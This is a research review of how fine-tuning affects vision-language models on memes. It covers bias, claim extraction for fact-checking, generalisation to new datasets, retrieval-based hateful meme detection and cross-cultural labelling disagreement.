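Training a model to recognise political slant requires labels, which are hard to get from individual memes. For *ArPoMeme*, Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,300 Arabic memes from Facebook pages that describe themselves as leftist, Islamist, pan-Arabist or satirical. They gave each meme its page's label, so annotators did not have to guess a poster's politics. But a leftist page also posts jokes with no particular slant, and a model trained on such labels might learn to recognise a page's fonts or logo rather than its politics. Only 235 of the memes are pan-Arabist, compared with 3,731 satirical ones. Zaghouani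 and colleagues did not train a model to predict ideology.

### Does the model learn the bias in its training data?

A model that learns to recognize prejudice in memes may also learn some of that prejudice. *Multimodal Understanding of Memes with Fair Explanations* (Zhong and Baghel, 2024) looked for bias in explanations by two early open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. One meme shows people running from a falling bomb labelled "Democracy". LLaVA described a race and praised the runners' unity and shared purpose, because it associated the word "democracy" with good things.

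Zhong and Baghel counted simple misreading as bias, along with prejudice towards a group or gender, so their totals combine the two. An inaccurate caption could also introduce bias. When they gave LLaVA a mistaken caption that it had written itself, its explanation repeated the mistake and added a new bias. They lacked the computing power to fine-tune the models, so their study shows that models can produce biased explanations without being fine-tuned on memes. A biased explanation from a fine-tuned model therefore need not come from its fine-tuning data.

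There is still good reason to expect fine-tuning to pass on bias, because a model can learn any pattern that predicts its labels, fair or not. As the first section mentioned, a model trained on MAMI might learn to associate women with insults. MAMI supplies about a quarter of MemeLens's training examples, and 91% of the portrayals of feminists in the MAMI memes included in IRON-Meme are derogatory. Likewise, Zaghouani and colleagues found the most hostility in memes from Islamist and satirical pages, so a model trained on their data to detect it could learn to treat Islamic imagery in general as a sign of hostility.

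An ordinary test set would not reveal this unfair shortcut, because it has the same skew as the training set and a model using the shortcut would still score well. A better test would use memes that differ only in the group they mention, like those in the FBHM dataset, and compare the model's false alarms before and after fine-tuning. Shahroor and colleagues and Kmainasi and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results leave the question open.

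Explanations can also pass on bias when their writer has to justify a wrong label. GPT-4.1 wrote the training explanations for MemeLens under the instruction "You must justify the provided label," and the prompt gave it no option to dispute the label. With the Arabic meme about the phone call, for example, the model learned to defend a questionable label. After the last stage of training, it gave the expected label and confidently wrote that the meme uses "humor and familial rhetoric to influence perceptions".

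Kmainasi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can strengthen a skew. They trained a model on its own majority answers. On the Hateful Memes dataset, the model already leaned towards "not hateful", and after this training it recognized 64.4% of the hateful memes, down from 72.9%, or about 64 fewer out of 750. Its accuracy hardly changed. This skew is a preference for one label and doesn't involve a social group.

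The same procedure had the opposite effect on the Arabic memes, where the model became slightly better at recognizing the three rarer classes. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the unlabelled Arabic memes came from the same kinds of sources as the test memes, while the English ones came from other datasets. The second is that with four possible labels, the model's answers were less likely to agree on the most common one.

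## Does fine-tuning help models state what a meme claims?

Fine-tuning probably helps, but nobody seems to have published a direct test that trains a VLM to write out the checkable claims in memes and compares its statements before and after. In studies of related tasks, fine-tuned models get much better at choosing a meme's message from a list, and their written interpretations come closer to reference texts. But a model can get better at labeling memes while its explanations stay as poor as before.

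### Text, presupposition and claim

In *Multimodal Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, Teo, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a post that combines a picture of a COVID-19 and influenza test kit with the words "Packaging update" and an emoji. The post has few words and depends on the picture for its meaning, as many memes do, though it is not a meme itself.

The literal text only announces a new box, but it also carries a presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. A common test is to deny the statement or turn it into a question and see whether the presupposition remains. "The maker changed the box", "the maker didn't change the box" and "did the maker change the box?" all presuppose the undisputed fact that the kit already had a box.

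The fact-checkers tested a different statement, that COVID-19 is the same as influenza, which a reader has to infer. The box names both diseases, the word "update" suggests that influenza is a recent addition, and the emoji signals suspicion. The poster is presumably hinting that the two were always one disease. That is false. Different viruses cause them, and one kit can test for both.

Two systems built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to extract the claim. One described the picture, writing that a company called Fanttest sells the kit. The other repeated the text, writing that the kit has new packaging. A fact-checker who tested either statement could find it true and let the post through.

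### Better labels without better explanations

A classifier could label this post "misinformation" because many of the COVID-19 posts in its training data were false. Even if the label were correct, it would give a fact-checker no claim to test. The survey *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) reports that researchers usually treat claim detection as classification, with models predicting whether a claim is worth checking. MemeLens's improved misinformation score also measures classification, since none of the tests behind it requires the model to write a claim.

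Mei and colleagues found that training can affect a model's label accuracy and the quality of its explanations differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Hateful Memes dataset in several ways and had an AI judge compare its explanations with human ones. The table covers supervised training only, before any reinforcement learning.

| Training material | Hateful or not (F1 out of 100) | Explanation (out of 10) |
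|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 5.0 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 74.1 | 4.9 |
| Human-written reasons | 72.2 | 5.0 |
| Policy manual | 74.3 | 5.0 |

Label scores improved by six to eight points, but the explanations did not improve, even when the model trained on human-written reasons. Reinforcement learning then raised the explanation score to 5.7 for the model trained on human reasons and to 6.2 for the one trained on the policy manual. Training can therefore improve explanations, but better labels don't show that the explanations have improved.

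Supervised training on richer material improved the explanations in the ProKDA experiments, but Xu and colleagues found that ProKDA still fails on memes that leave both the insult and its target unstated. One such meme puts the absurd sentence "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" on a picture of a person to suggest that the person is extremely unintelligent. No word in the sentence is hostile, so a model has to infer the whole insult.

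### A detector that never writes the claim

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) comes closer to addressing what memes claim, at least in its theory. It argues that hateful memes combine false claims with a "presupposed context", meaning an assumption about who is good and who is bad, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of presupposition.

In the paper's main example, a white police officer shakes hands with a Black child under the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The caption portrays the officer as good and the child as bad. The paper identifies two falsehoods in the meme, which describes a friendly handshake as "capturing" and suggests that Black children are inherently criminal. If the picture showed police acting against young offenders, the same caption would express a value judgment without a false claim. A caption that describes a volcanic eruption as handing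 out "baked potatoes" is false but expresses no judgment of anyone, so the paper treats it as dark humour.

A fact-checker would want to test only the suggestion about Black children. Checking whether the officer really captured anyone would miss the point, and the claim that volcanoes serve potatoes needs no checking. Harmless ironic memes also often pair text with a picture that doesn't match it. A model that detects "false claims" in this broad sense could therefore still be poor at finding the claim worth checking.

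The paper's detector, SHIELD, gives a language model the meme and the question "Are there false claims?" It then combines the model's internal vector after the question with other features to classify the meme as hateful or not. The model never writes an answer to the question. The researchers fine-tuned the language model with LoRA on labels for hatefulness or harm, which don't record whether a meme contains false claims or what those claims are.

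SHIELD detects hateful memes well, with an AUROC of 0.875 on the Hateful Memes dataset, compared with 0.818 for the best earlier system the researchers tested. The part that uses the question reaches 0.867 on its own. That score may have little to do with the question being about false claims, because fine-tuning the same model with a neutral question might work just as well. SHIELD also separated fake from real news with 97.6% accuracy on one dataset, again without stating what was false.

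### Claims taken from fact-checkers' work

Teo and colleagues asked models to write claims. Their benchmark has 732 social media posts, mostly from X and Facebook, each with text and one or more images. They started from an existing collection of claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated and kept those with a link to the original post. The reference answer for each post is the claim from the fact-checkers' article.

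This gives the references a practical basis, because professionals had already decided these claims were worth checking. But a post can contain several claims, and a model may extract a reasonable one that the fact-checkers did not choose. In one post, the writer called a war image an AI-generated fraud and then described Ukrainian advances at length. The fact-checkers checked the claim about the image, while the models extracted the claim about captured villages.

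Teo and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, score each answer on three criteria. The first is how well the answer matches the fact-checkers' claim, from 1 to 4. The second is faithfulness, meaning that if the post is true, the extracted claim must be true. The third is whether a reader could understand the claim without seeing the post. "He did something yesterday" would fail this test.

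The table shows the average match with the fact-checkers' claims. For the third row, the prompt included up to five similar posts with their correct claims.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| Text and images | 3.11 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| Text, images and examples | 3.21 | 3.24 | 3.22 |
| MICE | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.13 |

A score of 3 means the answer partly matches but differs in ways that could affect the fact-check, so averages slightly above 3 leave plenty of room for improvement. Almost all the claims the models wrote could be understood without seeing the post, but they often misstated what the post claimed.

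Many of the failures involve posts that don't mean what they literally say. One post shows the prime ministers of India and Italy with the comment "Very cultured". According to the fact-checkers, the post claimed that Giorgia Meloni had refused to shake Narendra Modi's hand, but Gemini wrote only that the image shows the two leaders. A Thai post mocks a party's poorly attended rally by praising the people of Krabi for being "enlightened" above a picture of a sparse crowd. Gemini read the text literally and extracted a statement about the party and the monarchy.

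Models can also mistake an opinion for the claim. One poster joked that a costumed protester in Brazil was "less cool" than the "Q Shaman" of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Gemini gave this comparison as the claim, although it is an opinion and can't be fact-checked. The fact-checkers had tested whether such a protester appeared when a crowd invaded Brazil's congress.

A second benchmark, *M4FC*, gives a rough idea of how common these failures are. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) collected its claims from 22 fact-checking organizations and asked models to extract claims from screenshots of posts. They read 50 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best model they tested. Of these, 38 were accurate, nine were partly correct but lacked outside knowledge, and three were wrong because the model missed sarcasm. In one of the three, the extracted claim was the opposite of the correct one. Missing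 knowledge was the more common problem, as it was for many of the memes in earlier sections.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better. The posts are also easier than many memes, because they usually include a sentence or more of the poster's own words. Teo and colleagues chose posts that use images out of context, and they say their benchmark leaves out memes.

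### MICE: asking about intent first

To reduce literal readings, Teo and colleagues developed MICE, short for Multimodal Intent-aware Claim Extraction. It has three steps.

1. An image analysis service describes the picture, reads any lettering and adds tags such as "protest".
2. A VLM writes down the poster's intention, the tone, the events the post relates to, and the people or objects in the picture that matter.
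3. The VLM receives the post again with all these notes and some worked examples, and writes the claim.

MICE is a prompting framework and changes no model's weights. Whatever it gains is therefore no evidence for fine-tuning.

MICE gains very little on the full benchmark. Compared with the worked examples alone, it raised Gemini's match score by 0.04 and lowered those of the other two models by 0.09 each. It did much better on 50 posts where intent is critical. Four of the researchers scored those answers without knowing which system had produced them, and the average score rose from 2.60 to 3.31. The AI judge's scores rose even more, from 2.08 to 3.56.

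But Teo and colleagues picked those 50 posts to represent the failures MICE is designed to fix, so they show its best performance. By the AI judge's scores, MICE gained 50 × 1.48 = 74 points in total on these posts, but only about 732 × 0.04 = 29 points on the whole benchmark. It must therefore have lost about 45 points on the other 682 posts, or roughly 0.07 per post.

One of those losses came from a simple post about a Tunisian football executive giving an interview. Gemini extracted the claim correctly when given only examples, but with MICE it described a man in a turban at a desk with a laptop and an assault rifle, and left out the interview. Extra attention to the picture can evidently cause a model to miss a claim that the text already states.

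MICE also lowered the share of Gemini's claims that the AI judge found fully faithful to the post, from 70.5% to 54.9%. Some of this drop reflects real errors. For the Brazilian protester, for example, MICE added the date September 7, 2021, though the post gives no year. The criterion is also a poor fit for implied claims. "COVID-19 is the same as influenza" does not strictly follow from "Packaging update", so a model could lose marks for finding the right claim. The human raters, however, found MICE slightly more faithful on the 50 chosen posts, at 81% against 76%. But they hardly agreed with one another on this criterion, with an agreement score of 0.14 where 1 is full agreement, so neither their result nor the AI judge's is strong evidence.

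The worked examples are more relevant to training than MICE is. They raised all three models' match scores by 0.07 to 0.10, perhaps because they show what kind of statement fact-checkers look for. Fine-tuning on hundreds of such examples could teach this more thoroughly, but Teo and colleagues did not test this.

### MetaGPT: training a model to write interpretations

*MetaGPT* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to write what memes mean. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on about 32,000 question-answer pairs covering three tasks: deciding whether a meme contains a metaphor, naming the two things the metaphor connects, and interpreting the meme. In one meme, for example, an overloaded truck represents the poster's phone, and its cargo represents screenshots the poster will never use.

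GPT-4o drafted the interpretations by expanding existing annotations. One of the researchers corrected the drafts, and three others had to approve each one. They approved 94%.

Fine-tuning convincingly improved how well the model named the things a meme connects, which is a useful step towards stating its claim. On 100 hand-checked memes, the F1 score rose from 1.8 out of 100 for untuned LLaVA to 42.6 for MetaGPT, the fine-tuned model. MetaGPT still missed more than half of the connections.

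The evidence on full interpretations is weaker, because Xu and colleagues scored them only by their similarity to reference texts. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, rose from 17.5 to 45.3. This kind of score can be a very poor measure of whether an answer states the right claim. If the reference is "COVID-19 is the same as influenza", the answer "COVID-19 is not the same as influenza" gets a ROUGE-L of about 92 out of 100, because it keeps all six words in order and adds only one (precision 6/7, recall 1). "Flu and coronavirus are one illness" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

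Another reason for caution is that high overlap with the references evidently doesn't require much skill with metaphor. Without fine-tuning, CogVLM scored 42.1 on ROUGE-L, close to MetaGPT, but it was the worst of all the models at detecting metaphors and named almost none of the connections correctly.

Some of MetaGPT's gain probably comes from writing in the expected form. On BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, the share of the model's answer that matched the reference rose from 48.6 to 74.6, while the share of the reference that the answer covered rose only from 64.0 to 74.6. We would expect this pattern if untuned LLaVA wrote long answers with much extra material and training shortened them. The rise in coverage is better evidence that the content also improved, but it doesn't come purely from the training examples, because MetaGPT also receives extra views of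 each meme with the lettering removed.

### MemeQA: recognizing the message

*MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the multiple-choice test mentioned in the section on irony, avoids the problem of scoring free text. It has 9,031 questions about 950 English-language memes from Facebook, many of them political. Annotators first explained in a paragraph how they reached each meme's meaning. The researchers then turned the parts of each paragraph into questions about the picture, the background knowledge, the target, the attitude towards it, the intermediate conclusions and the intended message.

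Four open VLMs were fine-tuned with LoRA. All questions about a meme were kept in the same data split, so the models were tested on memes they had not seen during fine-tuning. Qwen2-VL-7B did best. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2-VL, untuned | Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, untuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All question types | 38.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 81.9 |
| Intended message | 44.7 | 85.1 | 59.6 | 97.9 |
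| Intermediate conclusions | 30.6 | 69.4 | 58.3 | 77.8 |
| Background knowledge | 27.8 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Attitude to the target | 43.8 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 87.0 |

The most relevant gain here, on the intended message, is large, but it appears to rest on only 47 test questions, based on the percentages. Fine-tuning helped much less with identifying the poster's attitude to a target. The model still tended to go by a meme's surface tone and miss the irony.

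Qwen2-VL's low starting score exaggerates the improvement from fine-tuning. The untuned model answered about 90% of the first version of the questions correctly, so Nguyen and colleagues had another model rewrite the wrong options until Qwen2-VL chose them more often. Part of its gain from fine-tuning therefore came from learning to reject options written to mislead it. This can't explain the whole gain, because LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP also improved by about 30 points, and nobody had tailored the options to them.

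People wrote the correct answers to the questions about messages and conclusions, while a language model wrote many of the wrong ones. So any of the four models might have learned during fine-tuning to recognize human writing without understanding the meme. The researchers removed questions that an untuned language model could answer without seeing the meme, but a model can learn from training to use patterns that an untuned model would not. Fine-tuning a model on the questions and options alone would show how much this matters.

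Choosing a message is also easier than stating one, because the correct message is already on the list. In a second version of the test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one option in most questions with "None of the above". Where this removed the only correct answer, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 67.6%. It often chose the next most plausible option instead, which suggests that it had been ranking the options more than working out the answer. On questions about the intended message, the fine-tuned model and untuned GPT-4o both scored 68.1% in this version.

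A meme's intended message may differ from the claim a fact-checker would test. One MemeQA meme uses the template of a woman yelling at a cat, with "Anti-Maskers" under the woman and "God" under the cat. Its intended message is that people who refuse masks are ignorant and are risking their lives. This criticism depends on the fact that COVID-19 is a life-threatening disease, which MemeQA includes as background knowledge. A model could answer the question about the message correctly without identifying that fact.

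### What a direct test would need

MemeQA and MetaGPT suggest that fine-tuning would help a model state a meme's claim, because the task requires recognizing the meme's message and putting it into words. Neither can show that the fine-tuned model would write the statement a fact-checker needs.

Two lines of work come closer to the task itself. *MemeSense* (2025) describes an earlier system, MemeGuard, that prompts a model to say what claims a meme is making, then uses the answer to help write a response to the meme. This is the right question, but it is used only as a prompt. In *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee (2023) fine-tuned small models to write what hateful memes imply, using human-written sentences about 2,982 memes. On a five-point scale, human raters gave one of these models 4.67 for fluency but only 2.68 for relevance, while the human-written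 sentences scored 4.81 for relevance. That model was among the weakest on automatic scores, and all the models in the study are far less capable than current VLMs.

The sentences that Hee and colleagues collected also describe attacks more than claims. One explains that a meme about Anne Frank disrespects Jews by making light of the Holocaust. That explanation helps a moderator, but it doesn't include any claim by the poster that a fact-checker could test.

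Researchers could already start on a direct test. M4FC has 2,284 training screenshots with matching claims. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned detectors of fake images on this dataset, with large gains, but only prompted models to state the claims. For posts without images, a 2025 competition described in *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) supplied training posts paired with clearly worded claims in 13 languages. Researchers still need a similar set for memes, along with human judges who can recognize a correct claim in different words.

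Such a set would also need memes that make no checkable claim, like the one about unused screenshots. The fact-checkers investigated only posts that contain a claim, so a model trained on their collections alone would never learn to answer that there is nothing to check. Untuned models already tend to find hidden meanings in memes that have none.

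## Do the gains hold for memes unlike the training data?

The gains mostly don't hold for new kinds of memes unless the model also gets labelled examples of them. In a test of three VLMs, training on a dataset raised AUROC on that dataset by 0.185 on average, while training on a different dataset lowered it by about 0.02. Comparing a new meme with similar labelled ones recovers part of the gain, but it requires hundreds or thousands of labelled memes from the new dataset. A model can also read the memes correctly and still score low on a new dataset, because the annotators may have defined hate differently.

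### Why memes drift

Many memes are about current events, so a dataset soon becomes dated. *MOMENTA* (2021) collected Covid-19 memes with searches such as "Wuhan virus memes" and "Work from home memes", and political memes with searches such as "Election-2020 vote counting memes". A model trained on these gets no examples of memes about later elections.

Templates also change over time. As Bates and colleagues describe, *Is This a Pigeon?* became popular in 2011 and returned in April 2018. By that June, a version with a female character had appeared, which some users took as a reference to gender transition. Pepe the Frog began as something like an emoticon and later also became a symbol of the American alt-right.

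The vocabulary changes too. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of text, distinguishes new expressions, such as "long covid", from old words with new meanings, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. Words can also become more offensive while keeping their meaning, as some terms for Asian communities did during the pandemic. A retrieval system like the one tested on MemeBench can look up a new name or event, but a coded word that looks ordinary may not prompt a search.

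The effect of time on text classifiers is well established. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites several studies in which classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. There is less evidence for memes. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026) found no usable benchmark for testing detectors on memes as they change, so it collected 2,000 memes posted on Twitter in 2025 and divided them by quarter. Most other studies train a model on one dataset and test it on another, which is a rough substitute for testing on memes from different periods.

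### Training on one dataset, testing on another

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on HarMeme, the Covid-19 dataset. Without fine-tuning, the model was 48.6% accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on HarMeme raised this to 79.1%, but the same fine-tuning on the Hateful Memes dataset left accuracy on HarMeme at 48.5%. These figures are the same in the preprint, whose AUROC results appeared in the section on toxicity, and in the version published in November 2025.

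Accuracy understates the decline, because LLaVA's threshold was badly set both before and after training on Hateful Memes. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.714 to 0.619, so the model had become worse at ranking Covid-19 memes.

The table shows AUROC for all three VLMs before training and after ordinary fine-tuning on a different dataset, which was HarMeme for the first column and Hateful Memes for the other two columns.

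| | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.637 → 0.638 | 0.714 → 0.619 | 0.676 → 0.691 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.611 → 0.613 | 0.672 → 0.664 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.719 → 0.711 | 0.648 → 0.630 | 0.762 → 0.711 |

Six of the nine scores fell, and the largest gain was 0.015. The study also covers three other datasets, giving 18 accuracy comparisons. Accuracy rose in seven and fell in eleven, with an average change of −0.3 points. Similarly, MemeLens reports that training a model on Hateful Memes alone hardly changed its average over 38 datasets.

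These VLMs date from 2023 and 2024, and the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning a newer one on one dataset would help with another.

The two datasets also differ in several ways at once. Hateful Memes contains memes rebuilt with stock photographs, and most of these memes are about religion, race, disability and gender. HarMeme contains real memes about the pandemic, and its annotators had different instructions. Because the datasets appeared within about a year of each other, the results are better evidence of the effects of changing topic and definition than of the effects of time.

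### RA-HMD: training the vectors, then taking a vote

Mei and colleagues designed a remedy called RA-HMD, for Retrieval-Augmented Hateful Meme Detection (an earlier version was called LMM-RGCL). It adds two small parts to the VLM. A two-layer network turns the model's last internal vector for a meme into a new vector of 1,024 numbers, and a logistic regression classifier uses that vector to estimate the probability ŷ that the meme is hateful.

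Stage 1 trains both parts together with LoRA adapters in the VLM. With y = 1 for a hateful meme and y = 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

L₁ = −log p(correct word | meme) − [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

If the VLM gives the word "hateful" a probability of 0.7 for a hateful meme and the classifier gives 0.6, the loss is 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87. The word term is meant to preserve the VLM's ability to write. In an earlier attempt, the researchers trained the VLM's last vector directly for classification. The model reached about 77% accuracy on Hateful Memes but could no longer produce coherent text.

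Stage 2 freezes the VLM and trains only the two small parts. It keeps the classifier's loss term and adds the contrastive loss described in the section on toxicity. The contrastive loss pulls each meme towards a close neighbour with the same label and pushes it away from one with the opposite label, so that a meme's nearest neighbours tend to share its label.

For an unfamiliar kind of meme, RA-HMD ignores the classifier and takes a vote. It finds the 20 labelled memes with the most similar vectors and computes

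p(hateful) = σ(v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + v₂₀s₂₀)

where s is each neighbour's similarity to the new meme, v is +1 for a hateful neighbour and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). With just three neighbours, two hateful ones at similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.7, the sum is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73.

### Which labelled memes the vote needs

The memes that vote come from the training set of the dataset under test. When Mei and colleagues trained a model on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, the vote could use 3,013 labelled HarMeme memes. The method therefore still needs labelled examples of the new kind of meme, although the model does not have to be retrained on them.

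The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2-VL-7B. "Trained elsewhere" means trained on HarMeme for the first row and on Hateful Memes for the rest. Harm-P contains memes about US politics, and MultiOFF contains memes about the 2016 US presidential election.

| | Labelled memes for the vote | Ordinary training elsewhere | RA-HMD trained elsewhere, with vote | RA-HMD trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
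| Hateful Memes | 8,500 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 82.1 |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 55.2 | 81.7 | 88.1 |
| MAMI | 9,000 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 79.9 |
| Harm-P | 3,020 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 91.6 |
| MultiOFF | 445 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 78.1 |

The vote helped on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On HarMeme, it came within about six points of a model trained on HarMeme itself, and LLaVA, which had scored 48.5%, reached 81.9%. On Harm-P, the gap was 27 points. On MultiOFF, where the vote had only 445 labelled memes, it did little better than the 61% that always choosing the more common label would give.

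Hateful Memes is a hard case for a nearest-neighbour vote. Its benign confounders are near-copies of hateful memes but have the opposite label, so the most similar neighbour can give the wrong label. This may be why 8,500 labelled memes raised the score by only about five points.

Someone who has 3,000 labelled memes could instead train on them. Mei and colleagues report that training RA-HMD takes about four hours on one consumer graphics card and costs about a dollar, and training on the new dataset gave better results than the vote in all six cases. The vote's advantage is that a moderator can add a newly labelled meme and use it at once. The experiment doesn't show how well the vote works with a few dozen examples of a new trend, which is what a moderator would have in the first days.

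Putting labelled examples in the prompt was a poor substitute. Qwen2-VL-7B with standard fine-tuning reached 62.4% on HarMeme when its prompt included four examples from that new dataset. Adding more examples to the prompt of a model without fine-tuning did not reliably help.

### How much comes from the labels

Mei and colleagues' comparison on HarMeme is the most informative because they also tried the vote with models not trained with their method. All rows below are for Qwen2-VL-7B on HarMeme.

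| Training | How the model decides | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers in a word | 64.1% | 0.648 |
| RA-HMD on Hateful Memes | Answers in a word | 60.3% | 0.645 |
| RA-HMD on Hateful Memes | Classifier | 52.2% | 0.579 |
| None | Vote | 72.4% | 0.801 |
| Ordinary, on Hateful Memes | Vote | 75.4% | 0.845 |
| RA-HMD on Hateful Memes | Vote | 81.7% | 0.888 |

Without the vote, the model trained with RA-HMD did no better on HarMeme than the untuned model. Its classifier, which is 82.1% accurate on Hateful Memes, was about as accurate as random guessing on HarMeme.

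With the vote, an untuned model scored 8.3 points higher than it did with its own direct answers, and that part of the improvement comes from HarMeme's labels. Training on Hateful Memes added another 9.3 points, so it taught the model something useful about Covid-19 memes, even though the model's direct answers about them were poor. The training evidently helped the model group the memes more usefully, but the model still couldn't tell which ones HarMeme's annotators would call harmful.

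The contrastive stage accounts for a modest share of this. With Stage 1 alone, the vote was 78.7% accurate on HarMeme, three percentage points lower than with the full method.

Mei and colleagues also ran a cruder test with unfamiliar images, adding black and white dots to the Hateful Memes test set. Performance fell by 6.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.6 with RA-HMD's classifier and 5.2 with the vote. The vote's drop was 3.4 points when the labelled collection also included dotted images.

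### General abilities and explanations

Fine-tuning on memes can make a VLM worse at other tasks. Mei and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on Hateful Memes, then tested them on three general benchmarks: MMMU (university-level questions with images), SEED-Bench (broad image understanding) and GQA (questions about the contents of photographs). Ordinary fine-tuning lowered all six scores by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The largest drop was on GQA, where the smaller model fell from 60.4% to 57.0%. With RA-HMD, every score stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

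That is good evidence that RA-HMD does little harm to short answers about images, though it doesn't cover longer writing such as detailed descriptions. But the Hugging Face release page for a version trained on Harm-P, *Qwen2 VL 7B Harm P LMM RGCL*, warns of weaker results on general captioning and unrelated classification.

RA-HMD's explanations also beat those from ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o mini compared both with human explanations of memes in the Hateful Memes validation set. It chose RA-HMD's in 61.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.7%, and the rest were ties. In separate ratings out of 10, RA-HMD's explanations averaged 7.5 and the other model's averaged 6.6. For a meme showing a person with a gun to their head and the words "modern japanese", the ordinarily fine-tuned model described the picture and found nothing offensive, while RA-HMD wrote that the meme associates Japanese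 people with suicide.

But in all three published examples, the ordinarily trained model also answered that the meme was not hateful. The judge knew the right answer, so some of RA-HMD's advantage must come from its more accurate labels. The comparison also didn't include an untuned model, so RA-HMD may have improved the VLM's explanations or may only have avoided the harm that ordinary fine-tuning did. The contrastive stage didn't affect the explanations, because it doesn't train the part of the model that writes, and the researchers took the explanations from the model after Stage 1. All these tests used the dataset that the model had trained on, so they don't show whether it explains unfamiliar memes any better.

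### What counts as hate

The same meme can be correctly labeled hateful in one dataset and harmless in another because the datasets define their labels differently. HarMeme's annotators sorted memes into "very harmful", "partially harmful" and "harmless", and researchers usually merge the first two. An annotator could reasonably choose "partially harmful" for a meme that calls a politician a murderer over the handling of the pandemic, even though it doesn't attack anyone's religion, race or gender. A model that learned from Hateful Memes to classify such attacks as not hateful would be marked wrong on HarMeme for applying what it learned.

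Mei and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show how much the definition in a prompt can matter. One prompt covered "any hateful content or any social abuse" for every dataset. Another named what the dataset's annotators were looking for, such as misogyny or hate related to the Pride movement.

| | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 66.4% | 71.3% |
| HarMeme | 68.4% | 72.9% |
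| MAMI | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| Harm-P | 55.4% | 63.1% |
| MultiOFF | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| PrideMM | 63.8% | 75.3% |

The specific prompt raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average, though the definition may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also described the model as an expert. GPT-4o did worse than Qwen2-VL-7B with the RA-HMD vote on all six datasets when given the general prompt, but better on three of them when given the specific one. The specific prompt therefore brought GPT-4o roughly level with the smaller model, which had a collection of labelled memes to draw on.

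Some labels may come from models rather than people. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), three VLMs label each meme as hateful or not. Where these labels go uncorrected, a high score partly measures agreement with those three models.

### Annotators from different cultures

People can also disagree about how to label the same meme. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, Von Der Wense and Lauscher (2025) made 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions and had people from five countries label them. On average, two countries gave a meme the same label 74% of the time. The United States and India agreed least, at 67%.

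Any two groups of people will disagree about some memes. When the researchers formed groups at random instead of by country, the groups agreed 79% of the time. So about four-fifths of the average disagreement between countries (21 of 26 points) would have occurred anyway, and the remaining 5 points are associated with culture. The gap attributable to culture is larger between the United States and India, at about 12 points.

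Any disagreement between two countries' labels affects a model's score, whatever its cause. A model that reproduced the American labels perfectly would be 67% accurate when scored against the Indian ones. In *Multi3Hate*, the answers of untuned VLMs matched the American labels best in 42 of 50 combinations of model and set-up.

The memes in Multi3Hate come from English-language sources, so they probably understate the difficulty. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead combined existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They trained two specialised detectors, Pro-Cap and PromptHate, on each language in turn and tested them on the others. PromptHate did well when the two languages were close, such as Spanish and Italian, but fell far below the general-purpose models when they were distant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without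 fine-tuning and with English instructions, varied less across languages, with F1 scores from 0.61 on Bengali to 0.76 on Arabic.

This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuned VLMs, since both detectors are older systems that convert the meme to text and classify that text. The datasets also differ in more than language. The share of hateful memes ranges from 13% in the Arabic set to 58% in the German one, and the Spanish set has a third label for inappropriate content. The German set has just 179 memes, and Wang and colleagues credit it to Multi3Hate, so it may not be native German material.

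Translating the captions into English, a common shortcut, lowered every model's scores. One Arabic meme shows someone reacting with exaggerated innocence during a couple's quarrel, with a caption that literally means "You made me hate girls". In colloquial Arabic this is harmless exasperation, but in English it resembles a statement of hatred for women, and a model flagged it. Native speakers had rated the Arabic translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so even a good translation can lose the tone that determines the label.

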